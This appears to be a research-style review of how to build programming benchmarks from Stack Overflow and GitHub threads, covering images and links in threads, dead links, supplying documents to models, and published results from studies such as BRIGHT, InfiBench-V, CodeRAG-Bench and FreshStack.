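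Fourney and Morris (2013), in *Enhancing Technical Q&A Forums with CiteHistory*, surveyed software engineers and analysed browser logs. They found that askers and responders typically do extensive research online before they write, and that they don't always link to what they found, so the links in an answer are an incomplete record of what the responder read.

*ChatGPT vs LLaMA* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2024) reports that Stack Overflow users asked 674,425 questions and wrote about 1.67 million comments between July and November 2022. That is about 2.5 comments per question, though some of the comments were on answers. By the end of the period, 63% of the questions had an answer and 32% had an accepted one. The unanswered questions were not necessarily skipped, since some may never have reached anyone who knew the subject, and people who asked in late November had only days to get a reply.

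The model has to attempt every question in a benchmark, whereas human responders chose questions they thought they could answer. Even if every question has an accepted answer, probably no single responder could have answered them all.

The model also has advantages. It is given the edited version of the question, and its training data includes far more documentation than any person could read.

### How many threads contain images

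*Understanding the Role of Images on Stack Overflow* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) found images in 1.43 million of 18.7 million questions posted up to December 2019, or 7.6%. The share was above 10% in every year from 2016. It varied by subject, and reached 20.3% for questions about CSS, the language that controls how web pages look.

The researchers then examined one image from each of 384 questions. Most (58%) showed a user interface, such as a menu or an input screen. Diagrams made up 11%, program results 10%, error messages 9% and source code 5%. Of all the images, 45% showed a result the asker wanted to get rid of, 13% showed the result they wanted, and 37% gave general context.

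Wang and colleagues judged that 68% of the questions with images could not be understood without the image. If that share holds for all such questions, about 5% of all questions posted up to 2019 would depend on an image, and about 7% or more of those posted from 2016 onwards.

A second study, *Image-based Communication on Social Coding Platforms* (Nayebi and Adams, 2023), found that posts depend on images more often. Developers assessed 22,561 images from Stack Overflow and Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker, and in 86.9% of cases they thought a reader was unlikely to understand the post without the image. The two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable, because Nayebi and Adams included bug reports and, on Stack Overflow, covered only Python, Java and JavaScript. They also found that the number of posts with images on the two sites doubled between 2013 and 2022.

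### How many threads contain links, and what the links are for

Links are more common than images. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Broken External Links on Stack Overflow*, tested the links to other websites in a data dump from June 2019. They found a broken link in 620,837 questions, or 16.8% of the questions with links, which implies that about 3.7 million questions had links. The same calculation gives about 8.2 million answers with links.

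Stack Overflow held 19 million questions and 28 million answers at the end of that year, according to *Contextual Documentation Referencing on Stack Overflow* (Baltes, Treude and Robillard, 2019), so roughly a fifth of questions and three tenths of answers linked to another site. These shares include links to images, which Stack Overflow stores on a separate website, but not links to other Stack Overflow threads.

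In *An Exploratory Study on the Repeatedly Shared External Links on Stack Overflow* (2021), Liu, Zhang and colleagues sorted the 500 most popular link destinations into categories. These destinations received about 71% of all external links. Documentation sites received 18.2% of all links, official product sites 11.8%, image hosts 11.7%, and code repositories such as GitHub 9.4%. Another 8.2% went to sites where readers can run code in their browser.

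Links serve different purposes in questions and answers. In the 2020 study, researchers read 384 questions and 384 answers with broken links and worked out what each link had been for.

| Purpose of the link | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Show a working example, such as a demo page or code | 65% | 22% |
| Explain a concept, a step or a claim | 22% | 70% |
| Show a page the asker had already tried | 13% | 0% |
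| Point to related information | 0% | 8% |

Live links may have a different mix. Askers often delete a demo once they have solved the problem, so the sample probably overrepresents examples. Still, the table suggests that question resources mostly show the problem, while answer resources mostly help explain the solution.

Baltes and colleagues looked more closely at 759 links to documentation in threads about Android and about regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Some askers linked to a page to show they had already read it. One linked to an Android security guide and said they still got the same error after following it. A model that lacks the information on that page may recommend the fix that has already failed.

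They also found that only 36 of the 759 links came with a quotation from the page and only 84 with a summary, so at least 84% had neither. When a reference answer relies on such a link, the text that an LLM judge reads may leave out the information that solved the problem.

### The builder's options

A builder can handle threads with links and images in five main ways.

| What the builder does | What the score measures |
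|---|---|
| Drops the threads | How well the model answers questions that people can ask in plain text |
| Keeps them but shows only the text | What the model knows, mixed with how well it guesses what is missing |
| Supplies the question resources | How well the model answers from everything the asker posted |
| Supplies the answer resources as well | How well the model uses the right pages once it has them |
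| Gives the model web search and a machine to run code | How well the whole assistant, including its tools, solves the problem |

Dropping the threads, as StackEval does, takes little work and avoids questions that nobody could answer from the text. But it removes at least a fifth of CSS questions because of their images alone.

### Why a missing screenshot turns the test into guessing

One asker in the sample from Wang and colleagues complained that a screen in TYPO3, a website management system, looked ugly, and referred readers to an attached image. Without the image, a responder can't tell what is wrong. A model could name a common cause, such as a style file that failed to load, and sometimes be right. The text-only condition would give credit for a correct guess but not for the more sensible reply, which is to ask for the screenshot.

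In the exam benchmark *MULTI* (2024), seeing the image raised the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-4o by 35.6% on single-image questions, mainly because both models tended to decline to answer without it. The open models gained only about 3% on average. They may have guessed when the image was missing, or made poor use of it when they had it. Either way, a text-only ranking would have favoured models that answer without the image.

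The text-only condition is still useful, because people often forget to attach a screenshot when they ask a chatbot for help. A benchmark builder testing for this should give models credit for noticing that the image is missing. The accepted answer is a poor reference here, since the responder who wrote it had seen the image.

Supplying question resources is the fairest choice if the aim is to put the model in the position of a first-time reader of the thread. InfiBench-V, a benchmark of programming questions that depend on images, takes this approach. The model still can't search, run code or ask for more detail.

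### Why answer resources give away part of the solution

In one thread described in the 2021 study of links, the responder explained that the asker had run into a known error in Python's documentation and linked to the report on Python's bug tracker. The asker replied that they had not known about the tracker. Finding the report was most of the work, so if the builder gives the model that page, the model only has to read it and repeat its contents.

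Other answer resources reveal much less. In both samples from Baltes and colleagues, 22 of the 40 links to Wikipedia explained a general concept. A strong model already knows what a regular language is, so a Wikipedia page on the topic would hardly help it. The responder may have known too, and added the link only for the asker. A builder could therefore sort answer resources by purpose and withhold those that contain the solution.

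Giving a model all the answer resources helps diagnose its failures. If it fails with the question resources but succeeds once it has the responder's pages, it could probably reason about the problem but lacked the facts. *SWE-QA*, the benchmark of questions about code projects, offers some evidence that access to information matters. Three professional engineers rated answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without knowing how it had produced them. They gave higher ratings when software had retrieved relevant material for the model than when the model answered directly, and the highest ratings when the model worked as an agent.

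Giving a model pages found by search is fairer than giving it pages a responder chose, because the search can fail. BRIGHT, a test of search systems, uses the pages linked in forum answers to check whether a search finds the right material.

### When a closed test is the right one

A closed test, with no search or tools, is a good way to find out what a model knows. A company might need one if its programmers work on machines without internet access, or if it wants to know whether a round of training taught the model a new library. Closed tests are also easier to repeat, since search results change.

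A closed score becomes a problem when people use it to claim that a model is better or worse than human responders. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance and competence. A model with the underlying ability may still do badly on a task because of how the researchers set it up.

Guidance on comparing people and models generally favors equal conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and external tools as the AI system. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, calls for developers to state how much time human participants had and whether they could use the internet.

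Forum benchmarks can't easily follow this advice, because the responders finished their work years ago and nobody recorded how they did it. A proper comparison requires recruiting new people. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task in the same development environment as the model. They could question the same simulated business user and had a soft limit of four hours. They could also use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, so the results compare a model with people who had AI help. The model scored below the better of the two people on most tasks.

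Tests that allow open search and tools are usually the most relevant for programmers choosing an assistant, because coding assistants now routinely search the web and run code. A score from a test without these resources may understate how useful an assistant is, especially for recent software.

A model with open internet access may find the solution instead of working it out. *SWE-Journey* (2026) warns that even a model with only a command line can locate newer versions of a code project online, which may already contain the fix. For a forum question, the test's builder also has to block the original thread. The score will depend partly on the quality of the search tool, so the builder should report which one the model used.

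### An invented experiment with 200 threads

A builder can measure how much the question resources matter by testing a model on the same threads twice, once with the text only and once with the resources. In an invented example, the builder picks 200 threads that each contain a link or an image, and the model solves 110 with the text only and 128 with the resources.

| | Solved with resources | Not solved with resources | Total |
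|---|---|---|---|
| Solved from text only | 102 | 8 | 110 |
| Not solved from text only | 26 | 64 | 90 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

The score rises from 55% to 64%. To see whether this could be chance, the builder can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the threads where the result changed. The model gained b = 26 threads and lost c = 8. If the resources made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely, and the builder would expect about 17 of each. The test statistic is

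χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (26 − 8)² / 34 ≈ 9.5

A value this large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. An exact calculation, which treats the 34 changes as coin tosses, gives 0.3%. The resources almost certainly helped, probably by about 3 to 15 percentage points.

The pairing matters here because treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of 200 threads would have given the nine-point gap a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold. That method ignores the 166 threads where the result was the same in both runs, which show that the runs faced the same mixture of easy and hard questions.

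The eight losses may have occurred because a screenshot distracted the model, a linked page was out of date, or the model gave a different answer the second time, as models often do. The builder can check for this last cause by running the text-only condition twice. If about eight threads change from solved to unsolved between the two runs, the losses are probably noise.

A nine-point gain on these threads would raise the overall score on a general benchmark by only about 1.8 points if a fifth of its threads contained resources. A builder who tested 200 random threads would probably miss the effect and might wrongly conclude that screenshots and links don't matter.

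### Models' answers compared with accepted answers

Several studies have compared models with responders on the same threads, usually with the models at a disadvantage. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave 517 questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. They chose a mix of popular and obscure, old and new questions. They converted each question to plain text, which would have removed any images, and pasted its title, body and tags into a new chat.

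The researchers labelled ChatGPT's answers sentence by sentence and compared them with the accepted ones. Of ChatGPT's answers, 52% contained incorrect information and 77% were longer than necessary. In a separate test, 12 programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and overlooked its errors 39% of the time. The ChatGPT model they tested is now several generations old.

Da Silva and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA-2 on 768 questions, half of them from before ChatGPT's release. They measured how similar each reply was to the accepted answer, and GPT-3.5's replies were significantly closer. Both models had more trouble with questions about frameworks and libraries. Similarity is weak evidence of quality, though, because a wrong answer can closely resemble a right one.

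Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Over-Answer*, used newer models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V4. They selected 363 Stack Overflow questions about chip-design languages and gave each to one of the models. The model saw the title and body and could not look anything up. Nineteen engineers with one to three years of experience then compared the replies with the accepted answers.

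| Engineers' judgement | Model's answer | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contains redundant solutions | 65.7% | 4.4% |
| Contains unnecessary background | 69.1% | 5.8% |
| Easier to read (6.6% were ties) | 58.3% | 35.1% |

The models' replies fully covered the main point of the accepted answer in 50.7% of cases, partly covered it in 41.3% and missed it in 7.7%. Hu and colleagues stress that a reply could differ from the accepted answer and still be correct. The engineers could see which answer came from a model, and usually only one engineer rated each question, so personal opinions about AI may have influenced the results.

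The test conditions might explain some of the redundancy. A human responder who is unsure can ask the asker for details or test a fix before posting a single solution. A model that can reply only once and can't run code has good reason to list several possibilities. It would be worth repeating the test with a model that can ask questions and run code.

All three studies compare a model's first attempt with a human answer that the asker accepted after having the chance to try it. A fairer comparison would include the human answers that the asker didn't accept. The studies are also hard to combine into a trend, because Kabir and colleagues counted errors while Hu and colleagues measured agreement with the accepted answer.

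### Conversations inside a real project

*CodeAssistBench (CAB)* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives models some of the resources that a one-reply test leaves out. It contains 3,286 questions that users posted on the GitHub pages of 214 software projects in seven languages. These pages resemble forum threads, but the people who answer are often the project's maintainers.

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to extract from each discussion a list of conditions that describe what the asker needed without prescribing a method. For example, "vectorized conditional selection" is an acceptable condition, but an instruction to use a particular NumPy function is too specific.

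1. A simulated user, played by a language model, posts the original question.
2. The model under test explores the project's code as it stood when the asker wrote the question. It can take up to five steps before each reply, such as opening a file or running a command.
3. The simulated user compares the reply with the conditions and answers with a follow-up question, a clarification or a sign that the problem is solved. Similar exchanges from past discussions guide its wording.
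4. The conversation ends when the user is satisfied or after ten turns.
5. Claude Sonnet 3.7 grades the whole conversation as correct, partially correct or incorrect. If the question needs a special software environment, the solution must also work when run.

In one test, the user wants to change the ports that an application and its proxy use, to avoid a clash with other programs. A good reply explains how to change the application's port and that the proxy's port doesn't need to change. Claude Haiku 3.5 was unclear about the proxy, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini covered both points.

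Kim and colleagues ran six models on a sample of 544 questions. GPT-4.1 mini did best, fully solving 29.14% of the questions from established projects and 16.49% (32 of 194) of those from projects created after November 2024. On the newer projects it solved only six more questions than the runner-up, so the ranking is uncertain.

The researchers contrast these scores with success rates of 70 to 83% on Stack Overflow questions. Part of the gap comes from differences in the models and the grading. The higher scores are from other models, and the 83% matches o1-preview's score on StackUnseen. StackEval's judge also accepts a reply that leaves out minor details, while here a reply must meet every condition to be graded fully correct.

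The researchers blame the lower scores on newer projects mainly on software versions released after the models were trained, and to a lesser extent on thinner documentation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 74% when they tested it on 50 artificial projects with extensive documentation, compared with 11.34% on the real new projects. The artificial projects may also have been easier in other ways. But if the researchers' explanation is right, giving models current documentation should raise their scores considerably.

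The automatic grading is fairly weak. Two engineers graded 310 replies and agreed with each other 78.28% of the time, while the automatic judge agreed with them 65.92% of the time on average. Kim and colleagues report this as 84.2% of the human level, which is the ratio of those two rates, not the judge's accuracy. Contractors who checked the conditions considered 86.3% of them accurate but only 65.7% complete, so a model could sometimes satisfy the judge without meeting all the asker's needs.

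CodeAssistBench also excludes every discussion that contains a web address, image or video, so a model gets the project and a simulated user to talk to, but never a screenshot. The simulated user may help more than a real one would, because it is given the requirements for a good answer from the start.

More recent benchmarks try to make the conversation more realistic. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), the simulated user's opening message comes only from the title of the GitHub issue, so the model has to ask for the details. *UserSWE* (2026) points out that simulated users usually keep the same manner throughout, while real developers change theirs from turn to turn. Its simulator therefore varies the user's manner as well. *SWE-Together* (2026) classifies CodeAssistBench as having real tasks but no real user sessions.

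The project files need upkeep as well. Kim and colleagues released 149 questions on which both engineers agreed about at least one model's reply, and the verified set has since grown to 274. *ReConMem* (2026) could run only 268 of these, because some projects were no longer available or would not download.

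## Supplying the images and linked pages

To give a model the resources the human responders had, a test builder must collect and store them. Images are fairly easy to collect because Stack Overflow keeps its own copies of most of them. Linked pages are harder because they are on other websites and may have changed or disappeared since the responder read them.

### How InfiBench-V chose its image questions

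InfiBench-V tests models on Stack Overflow questions that contain images. In *VisCodex*, researchers from Microsoft and Peking University describe how they built it:

1. They collected about 1 million questions with an image and an accepted answer.
2. They kept 40,000 recent questions that had attracted a lot of activity.
3. GPT-4o removed the questions it judged solvable from the text alone, which left 10,000.
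4. Experts picked 322 of these by hand, following InfiBench's approach to balancing subjects. They also shortened and reworded each question so that models would be less likely to recognise it.

The benchmark has 100 front-end questions, 95 on data science and machine learning, 75 on back-end work, 41 on mobile and desktop apps, and 11 on IT operations. All 41 mobile and desktop questions are about the language Dart, and 90 of the 95 data questions are about Python. Go, Ruby, Rust, C++ and R have only five or six questions each.

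GPT-4o kept a quarter of the questions it examined. In an earlier study of images by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, people judged that 68% of questions with images could not be understood without the images. The two figures come from different pools of questions, and GPT-4o also applied a different standard, since a model can sometimes solve a problem by guessing what the asker meant.

GPT-4o scored highest on the finished benchmark, with 79.9 out of 100. The best version of VisCodex, the researchers' own model, scored 78.6, and the open models InternVL3-78B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 77.3 and 75.2. The small model MiniCPM-V scored lowest, at 45.3. With 322 questions, chance can move a score by about two points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

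The researchers also compared their automatic grades with the verdicts of three graduate students, who judged 500 replies from five models. The automatic grades agreed with the students 86.1% of the time on average, while the students agreed with one another only 79.3% of the time. For this comparison, the researchers converted each score into a pass or a fail, but they do not give the threshold. If they chose it after seeing the students' verdicts, the reported agreement would be too high.

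### What a text-only run would have shown

*VisCodex* reports no run of InfiBench-V without the images, so the paper doesn't show how much they contribute to a model's score. If GPT-4o had scored 75 from the text alone, the images would have added only five points, and the benchmark would mostly measure programming knowledge. A text-only score of 40 would mean that the images accounted for half of its result. Models could also rank differently without the images, because one with strong programming skills and poor vision could still do well on questions that barely need them.

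Some of the questions seem to need their images very little. At least three of the five examples in the paper describe most of the problem in words. In one, the asker copied settings for the Mac's Terminal program from a guide and now gets errors every time it opens. The question refers to a screenshot, but its text also lists the errors, including "gt: command not found". That line is a strong clue to the accepted solution, that the guide's ">" signs had been copied as `&gt;`, the code web pages use for them. Another asker wants the position of an obstacle between a player and a target in a game, and the text gives the start and end of the shot and the distance to the obstacle. A third question comes with a diagram of three database tables, but its text already explains how they are related.

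This may be partly because GPT-4o judged the original questions before the experts reworded them. Someone who rewrites a question while looking at its screenshot can easily add some of the screenshot's content to the text.

A model can also get credit for a guess. One asker wants a chart like the one in the image, showing how common several variants are over time, preferably made with the Python library matplotlib. The keywords for that question are "stackplot" and "matplotlib". The asker already names matplotlib, and a model could plausibly guess "stackplot", since a stacked plot is a usual way to show shares over time.

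A builder could fix this with little effort by running several strong models on the final text without the images and removing the questions that most of them solve. This would be a better filter than asking one model for its opinion. It would also help detect training contamination, because a model that correctly answers a question that depends on a missing image may have seen the thread. Contamination is a risk for image questions too, since the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists Stack Overflow posts with images among that model's training data.

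### Other tests with images

Some benchmarks take their images from GitHub issues. SWE-bench, the best known of these, requires a model to edit a project's code until a set of tests passes, but few of its problems include images. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes SWE-bench Multimodal, which applies the same method to JavaScript projects for diagrams, interactive maps, syntax highlighting and web frameworks. OmniGIRL covers several programming languages and includes screenshots of faulty code and running programs, according to *Beyond NL2Code* (2026).

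That second survey also mentions MMCode, a set of 3,500 contest problems with 6,600 images, and notes that many of the images only illustrate what the text already explains. The presence of an image is therefore poor evidence that a problem depends on it.

*MM-BRIGHT* (2026) includes the comparison that InfiBench-V lacks. It uses Stack Exchange questions with images and asks a search system to find documents that would help, once from the text alone and once from the text and images. The difference shows how much the images help with searching, but not how much they help a model write an answer.

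### Turning links into gold documents

*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) uses links in forum answers to test search systems. Its posts come from Stack Overflow and six other Stack Exchange sites on subjects such as biology and robotics. Annotators browsed posts from newest to oldest and chose those with an answer that contained a link and had either been accepted or received more than five votes.

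A student then opened the linked pages, split them into passages and marked those that would help someone work out the answer. Two doctoral students in the relevant field checked the choices, and only passages that all three approved were kept. These became the gold documents. If none of the linked pages helped, Su and colleagues dropped the post. They also searched Google for pages on the same topic that did not help with the question, and stored passages from up to five of them for each post, so a search system can't succeed just by recognising the topic.

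The Stack Overflow part has 117 questions and 107,081 passages, with an average of seven gold passages per question. The researchers scored search systems with nDCG@10, which rewards a system for placing gold passages near the top of its first ten results:

DCG@10 = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for positions i = 1 to 10

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / (the highest DCG@10 possible for that question)

Here relᵢ is 1 if the passage in position i is a gold passage and 0 otherwise. For a question with seven gold passages, a system that ranks one of them first and finds no others scores 1 / 3.64, or about 27%.

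The best system scored 22.2% on the Stack Overflow questions, and BM25, a much older method that matches words, scored 18.4%. Searching with the asker's own text works badly because the text describes a symptom, while the useful page often describes a cause. Su and colleagues had a language model reason about the problem and draft an answer, then searched with that text. This raised average scores across the whole benchmark by up to 12.2 points, though the best average was still below 30%.

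### Whether BRIGHT's pages improve answers

Su and colleagues also tested whether the pages help a model write a better answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the questions with and without them, and the same model graded the answers. On Stack Overflow questions, the score rose from 81.8 without pages to 87.9 with the gold passages. Across all seven sites, it rose from 77.7 to 81.8 with the gold passages, but only to 79.6 with passages from the best search system, a little less than half the gain.

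The gain on Stack Overflow probably overstates how much linked pages help in general, because Su and colleagues had already removed every post whose links didn't help. The sample is also small, at 117 questions. The gold passages come from pages the responder cited, so if the grader compares a reply with the responder's answer, a reply based on those pages may look better partly because it makes the same points.

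### What happened when researchers cleaned the pages

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *BRIGHT+*, found that the stored pages had menus and contact links mixed in with the text, and passages that broke off mid-sentence. They used language models to remove the clutter and to split the pages where the topic changed. This cut the Stack Overflow collection from 107,081 passages to 3,894.

The best search score on the Stack Overflow questions rose from 22.2% to 36.4%, mostly because of the new way of splitting the pages. When Chen and colleagues cleaned the pages but split them the old way, the system that had scored 22.2% fell to 17.5%. BM25 fell from 18.4% to 11.6% on the fully processed pages.

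Some of the higher score may not reflect better searching. A collection with 96% fewer passages gives a system fewer chances to pick the wrong one. The software also cleaned gold passages less heavily than the rest and kept their formatting, which could have left differences that a search system can detect.

Better search raised the answer-quality score on the Stack Overflow questions only from 62.0 to 63.0. These scores can't be compared with the 81.8 and 87.9 from the original study, because the set-ups differed. But the small gain suggests that a builder who only wants to know how well a model answers questions can tolerate some clutter in the pages.

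### What BRIGHT-Pro changed

In *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) revised the gold documents and called the result BRIGHT-Pro. They found that many of the original gold passages were only weakly related to the questions.

Experts in each field first listed the separate points a good answer needs to cover and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. They used the forum answers only as a starting point, because those answers can be brief or out of date. They then dropped the old gold passages that supported none of the points and merged overlapping passages from the same page. Where a point lacked support, they searched the web for new pages. A second expert checked everything.

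The Stack Overflow part now has 115 questions and 109,188 passages. Each question has an average of 3.3 points to cover, and the average number of gold passages per question has fallen from seven to 4.6. Merging turns several short passages into a longer one, so the drop does not mean that less information is available.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the measure. Under the old one, a system could score well by finding five passages that all support the same point. The new measure halves the value of each further passage on a point that the system has already covered. The best system scored 67.7% on Stack Overflow questions and BM25 scored 40.2%. Both scores are much higher than BRIGHT's, but the new measure counts the first 25 results instead of ten and the gold passages are different, so the higher scores aren't evidence that searching has become easier.

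Finally, the researchers gave each search system to the same AI agent, which could search the stored pages repeatedly before answering. They tested the agent on 175 questions from all seven sites. GPT-5 rated the quality of each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a reference answer based on the experts' points and gold passages, rather than with the forum answer.

When OpenAI's GPT-5 mini could search only once, average answer quality ranged from 3.50 with the worst search system to 3.95 with the best. After three searches, the range was 4.07 to 4.31. When the model could decide for itself when to stop, BM25 led to answers almost as good as the best system's (4.42 and 4.43), but took 5.7 searches on average instead of 5.1. An agent can make up for a weak search tool by searching again with more specific words.

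On one question about the robot simulator Gazebo Garden, the agent searched thirteen times without finding either gold document and wrongly concluded that a plugin was out of date. The experiments compare search systems but include no run without search, so they don't measure how much the pages help.

### Documents for programming tasks

*CodeRAG-Bench* (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2024) tested models on existing coding benchmarks with no documents, with documents from a search, and with gold documents.

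For each problem in DS-1000, Wang and colleagues identified the library functions in the reference answer, looked up their entries in the official documentation, and checked the matches by hand. This gave an average of 1.4 gold entries per problem. They did the same for ODEX, which covers 79 Python libraries. For SWE-bench, the gold documents are instead the project files that the real fix changed.

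The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The middle column gives the best result from five search methods, which slightly favours searching.

| Task and model | No documents | Documents from search | Gold documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.7 | 37.4 | 42.9 |
| ODEX, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| ODEX, 20 least-used libraries, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.2 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
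| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4o | 2.3 | 21.7 | 30.7 |

For common libraries, even the correct documentation did not help GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o did slightly worse with it on DS-1000, falling from 52.7% to 51.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had already memorised how to use these libraries. Giving the models search results lowered scores substantially on DS-1000, probably because most of the results were irrelevant. The best search method scored only 33.1% on nDCG@10.

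DS-1000 runs on old software, so documentation for a newer version may lead a model to use a function that doesn't exist in the test environment. A builder who supplies documentation should match it to the installed libraries.

The gain on rare libraries is based on very few problems. Every score on that subset is a multiple of 1/29, which suggests it has 29 problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo's improvement from 17.2% to 24.1% would then mean it solved two more problems. The result is plausible, since models should need documentation most for tools they have rarely seen, but it needs a larger test.

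The gain on SWE-bench is much larger, but its gold documents identify the files to change. Finding those files is a big part of the work, so the 30.7% measures how well GPT-4o could write a fix once someone had located the problem.

### Recent questions and project repositories

For *FreshStack*, Thakur, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on topics that models had seen less of. They chose five topics that had appeared on Stack Overflow since 2023: LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models; versions 7 and 8 of YOLO, which detects objects in images; recent versions of the web frameworks Laravel and Angular; and version 4 of the game engine Godot. They kept questions from January 2023 to June 2024 that had accepted answers.

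The researchers collected the code and documentation from four to ten GitHub projects per topic, rather than following the links in the answers, and split the files into passages of up to 2,048 tokens. GPT-4o then broke each question and its accepted answer into about three short facts, called nuggets. The researchers searched the passages in several ways for support for each nugget, including with the accepted answer itself, and GPT-4o judged which passages supported which nuggets.

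They then removed every question with an unsupported fact. Together with an earlier cut, this eliminated more than 40% of the questions and left 672. The filter makes the benchmark fair to search systems, because the information they need is always available. But the results are weak evidence about questions whose solutions exist only in someone's experience or on a site outside the chosen projects.

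An expert checked GPT-4o's work on 60 LangChain questions. About 90% of the facts were useful and not repetitive, and few were missing. GPT-4o was less reliable at judging which passages supported a fact, as 16.6% of the passages it accepted did not. One such error seldom matters for LangChain, where each fact has an average of 5.7 supporting passages. The expert looked only at accepted passages, so the check doesn't show how often GPT-4o rejected a passage that did support the fact.

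The table shows the average share of the facts that GPT-4.1's answers fully covered. In the last column, the researchers searched with the facts from the accepted answer, which a real user wouldn't have.

| Topic | No documents | Search with the question | Search with the answer's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 56.4% | 61.0% | 65.1% |
| YOLO | 64.7% | 62.4% | 66.7% |
| Laravel | 62.1% | 66.0% | 69.6% |
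| Angular | 59.7% | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| Godot | 57.3% | 59.5% | 66.8% |

Documents from the ordinary search added about three points on average, and those from the search with the answer's facts added about eight. These gains are larger and more consistent than on DS-1000, which fits the idea that documents help most with unfamiliar software. But GPT-4.1's training data runs to June 2024, when the last questions appeared, so it may cover some of the software or even include the threads. GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, gained about as much from the documents.

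Even with the best documents, GPT-4.1 missed around a third of the facts. It may have overlooked some of the information, or it may have given a different solution that would have worked.

### How many links still work

A builder who follows links in old answers will find that some are dead. Liu and colleagues tested about 12.4 million links from Stack Overflow in December 2019 and retested the failed ones a month later from another country. Of the links in current posts and comments, 14.2% failed both times. Older links failed more often, and the rate reached 22.9% for those posted in August 2008, the site's first month. Among accepted answers with links, 10.7% had at least one dead link.

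The test may have counted some working pages as dead. To save bandwidth, the researchers requested only the header of each page. In about 3% of the failures, the site refused that type of request, and in another 13% it refused access, which a site may do to a program but not to a person with a browser. But the test also counted a page as working if it still loaded but no longer contained what the responder wanted to show.

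The figures are also seven years old, and the share of dead links has probably grown. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (2024) found that 29.8% of links to code and data in research papers from 2017 were dead, compared with 4.8% in papers from 2022. Links to temporary file-sharing services failed most often.

Comments are little help in finding dead links, because readers had reported them in fewer than 2% of the affected posts. Repairs don't always last. One accepted answer about reading a type of smart card relied on a linked document. Readers repeatedly reported the link dead from 2014 on, and the responder repaired it at least once, but in 2020 he wrote that he had lost the file.

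Dropping threads with dead links also changes what a benchmark covers, because dead links are especially common in older threads and in questions about web technologies such as JavaScript and CSS. BRIGHT's annotators worked backwards from the newest posts, which would have helped them avoid many dead links but skewed their sample towards recent questions.

### Getting the page as it was

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores old copies of web pages, and programs can request the copy closest to a given date. *18 Million Links in Commit Messages* (2023) used it to track how 1,145 linked pages changed over two years. The service returns an empty reply if it has no copy. The closest copy may be from well before or after the requested date, so a builder has to check its date.

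For code projects, the version history provides an exact copy for any date. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the LangChain part of FreshStack from the last version of each project before a chosen day in October 2024, and again for October 2025. Between those dates, the main LangChain project shrank by 67% as its developers reorganised and removed documentation.

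Despite this, the 2025 files supported all but one of the 640 facts, though much of the support had moved to other projects. The main LangChain project supplied half of the supporting passages in 2024 and a quarter in 2025. For one question about an import error, 92% of the supporting passages came from LangChain in 2024. In 2025 they came from six projects, most often LangChain's competitor LlamaIndex.

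Kuissi and colleagues conclude that the benchmark holds up well. The ranking of search systems barely changed on one of their three measures, though it changed more on the other two. But a passage about LlamaIndex may support a general fact without telling a LangChain user which line of code to write, so it would be worth checking whether models still write working LangChain answers from the newer files.

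Which version of a linked page to supply depends on what the builder wants to measure. To recreate the responder's situation, the builder needs the page as it stood when the responder answered. FreshStack's files are later, because the researchers copied the projects after the questions were posted, and by then the developers may have fixed a bug or documented the solution. To test whether a model can help someone today, the builder needs current pages, current software and a reference answer that still works.

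A builder who wants to recreate the responder's situation could handle each link as follows:

1. Note when the responder added the link, which may be later than the date of the answer.
2. For a page in a code project, take the last version before that date. For other pages, ask the Wayback Machine for the closest copy and check its date.
3. Open the copy and make sure it contains what the answer relies on. A link that redirects to a site's home page counts as dead.
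4. Save the text, and any images that matter, with the benchmark, so that later users test models on the same material.
5. Keep a count of the threads dropped because a page was missing, and report it.

Links in questions need an extra check because they often lead to a demo of the problem. Even if the page still loads, the asker may have fixed it since posting, in which case the model would not see the fault.

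### Long pages and pages that contain the solution

Some linked pages are very long. When Su and colleagues stopped splitting the web pages in BRIGHT, pages in some subjects averaged 40,000 tokens. The best search system then ranked a correct page first for only 27.8% of questions on average, even though it had far fewer pages to choose from.

Long pages can also make a model's answers worse. In one of the tests by Wang and colleagues, on HumanEval's short Python problems, the score was 6.7% with whole tutorials, 27.4% with only the beginning of each one, and 31.1% when the tutorials were split before the search. Newer models can read much longer texts, so the effect is probably smaller now. A builder can test this by giving a model the full page and the relevant passage in separate runs.

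Other pages contain the answer. One responder quoted in the study of dead links wrote a partial solution and linked to a blog post for the full code. In an extreme case, CodeRAG-Bench's gold documents for HumanEval are the solutions themselves, and GPT-4o's score rose from 75.6% to 92.6% when it was given them.

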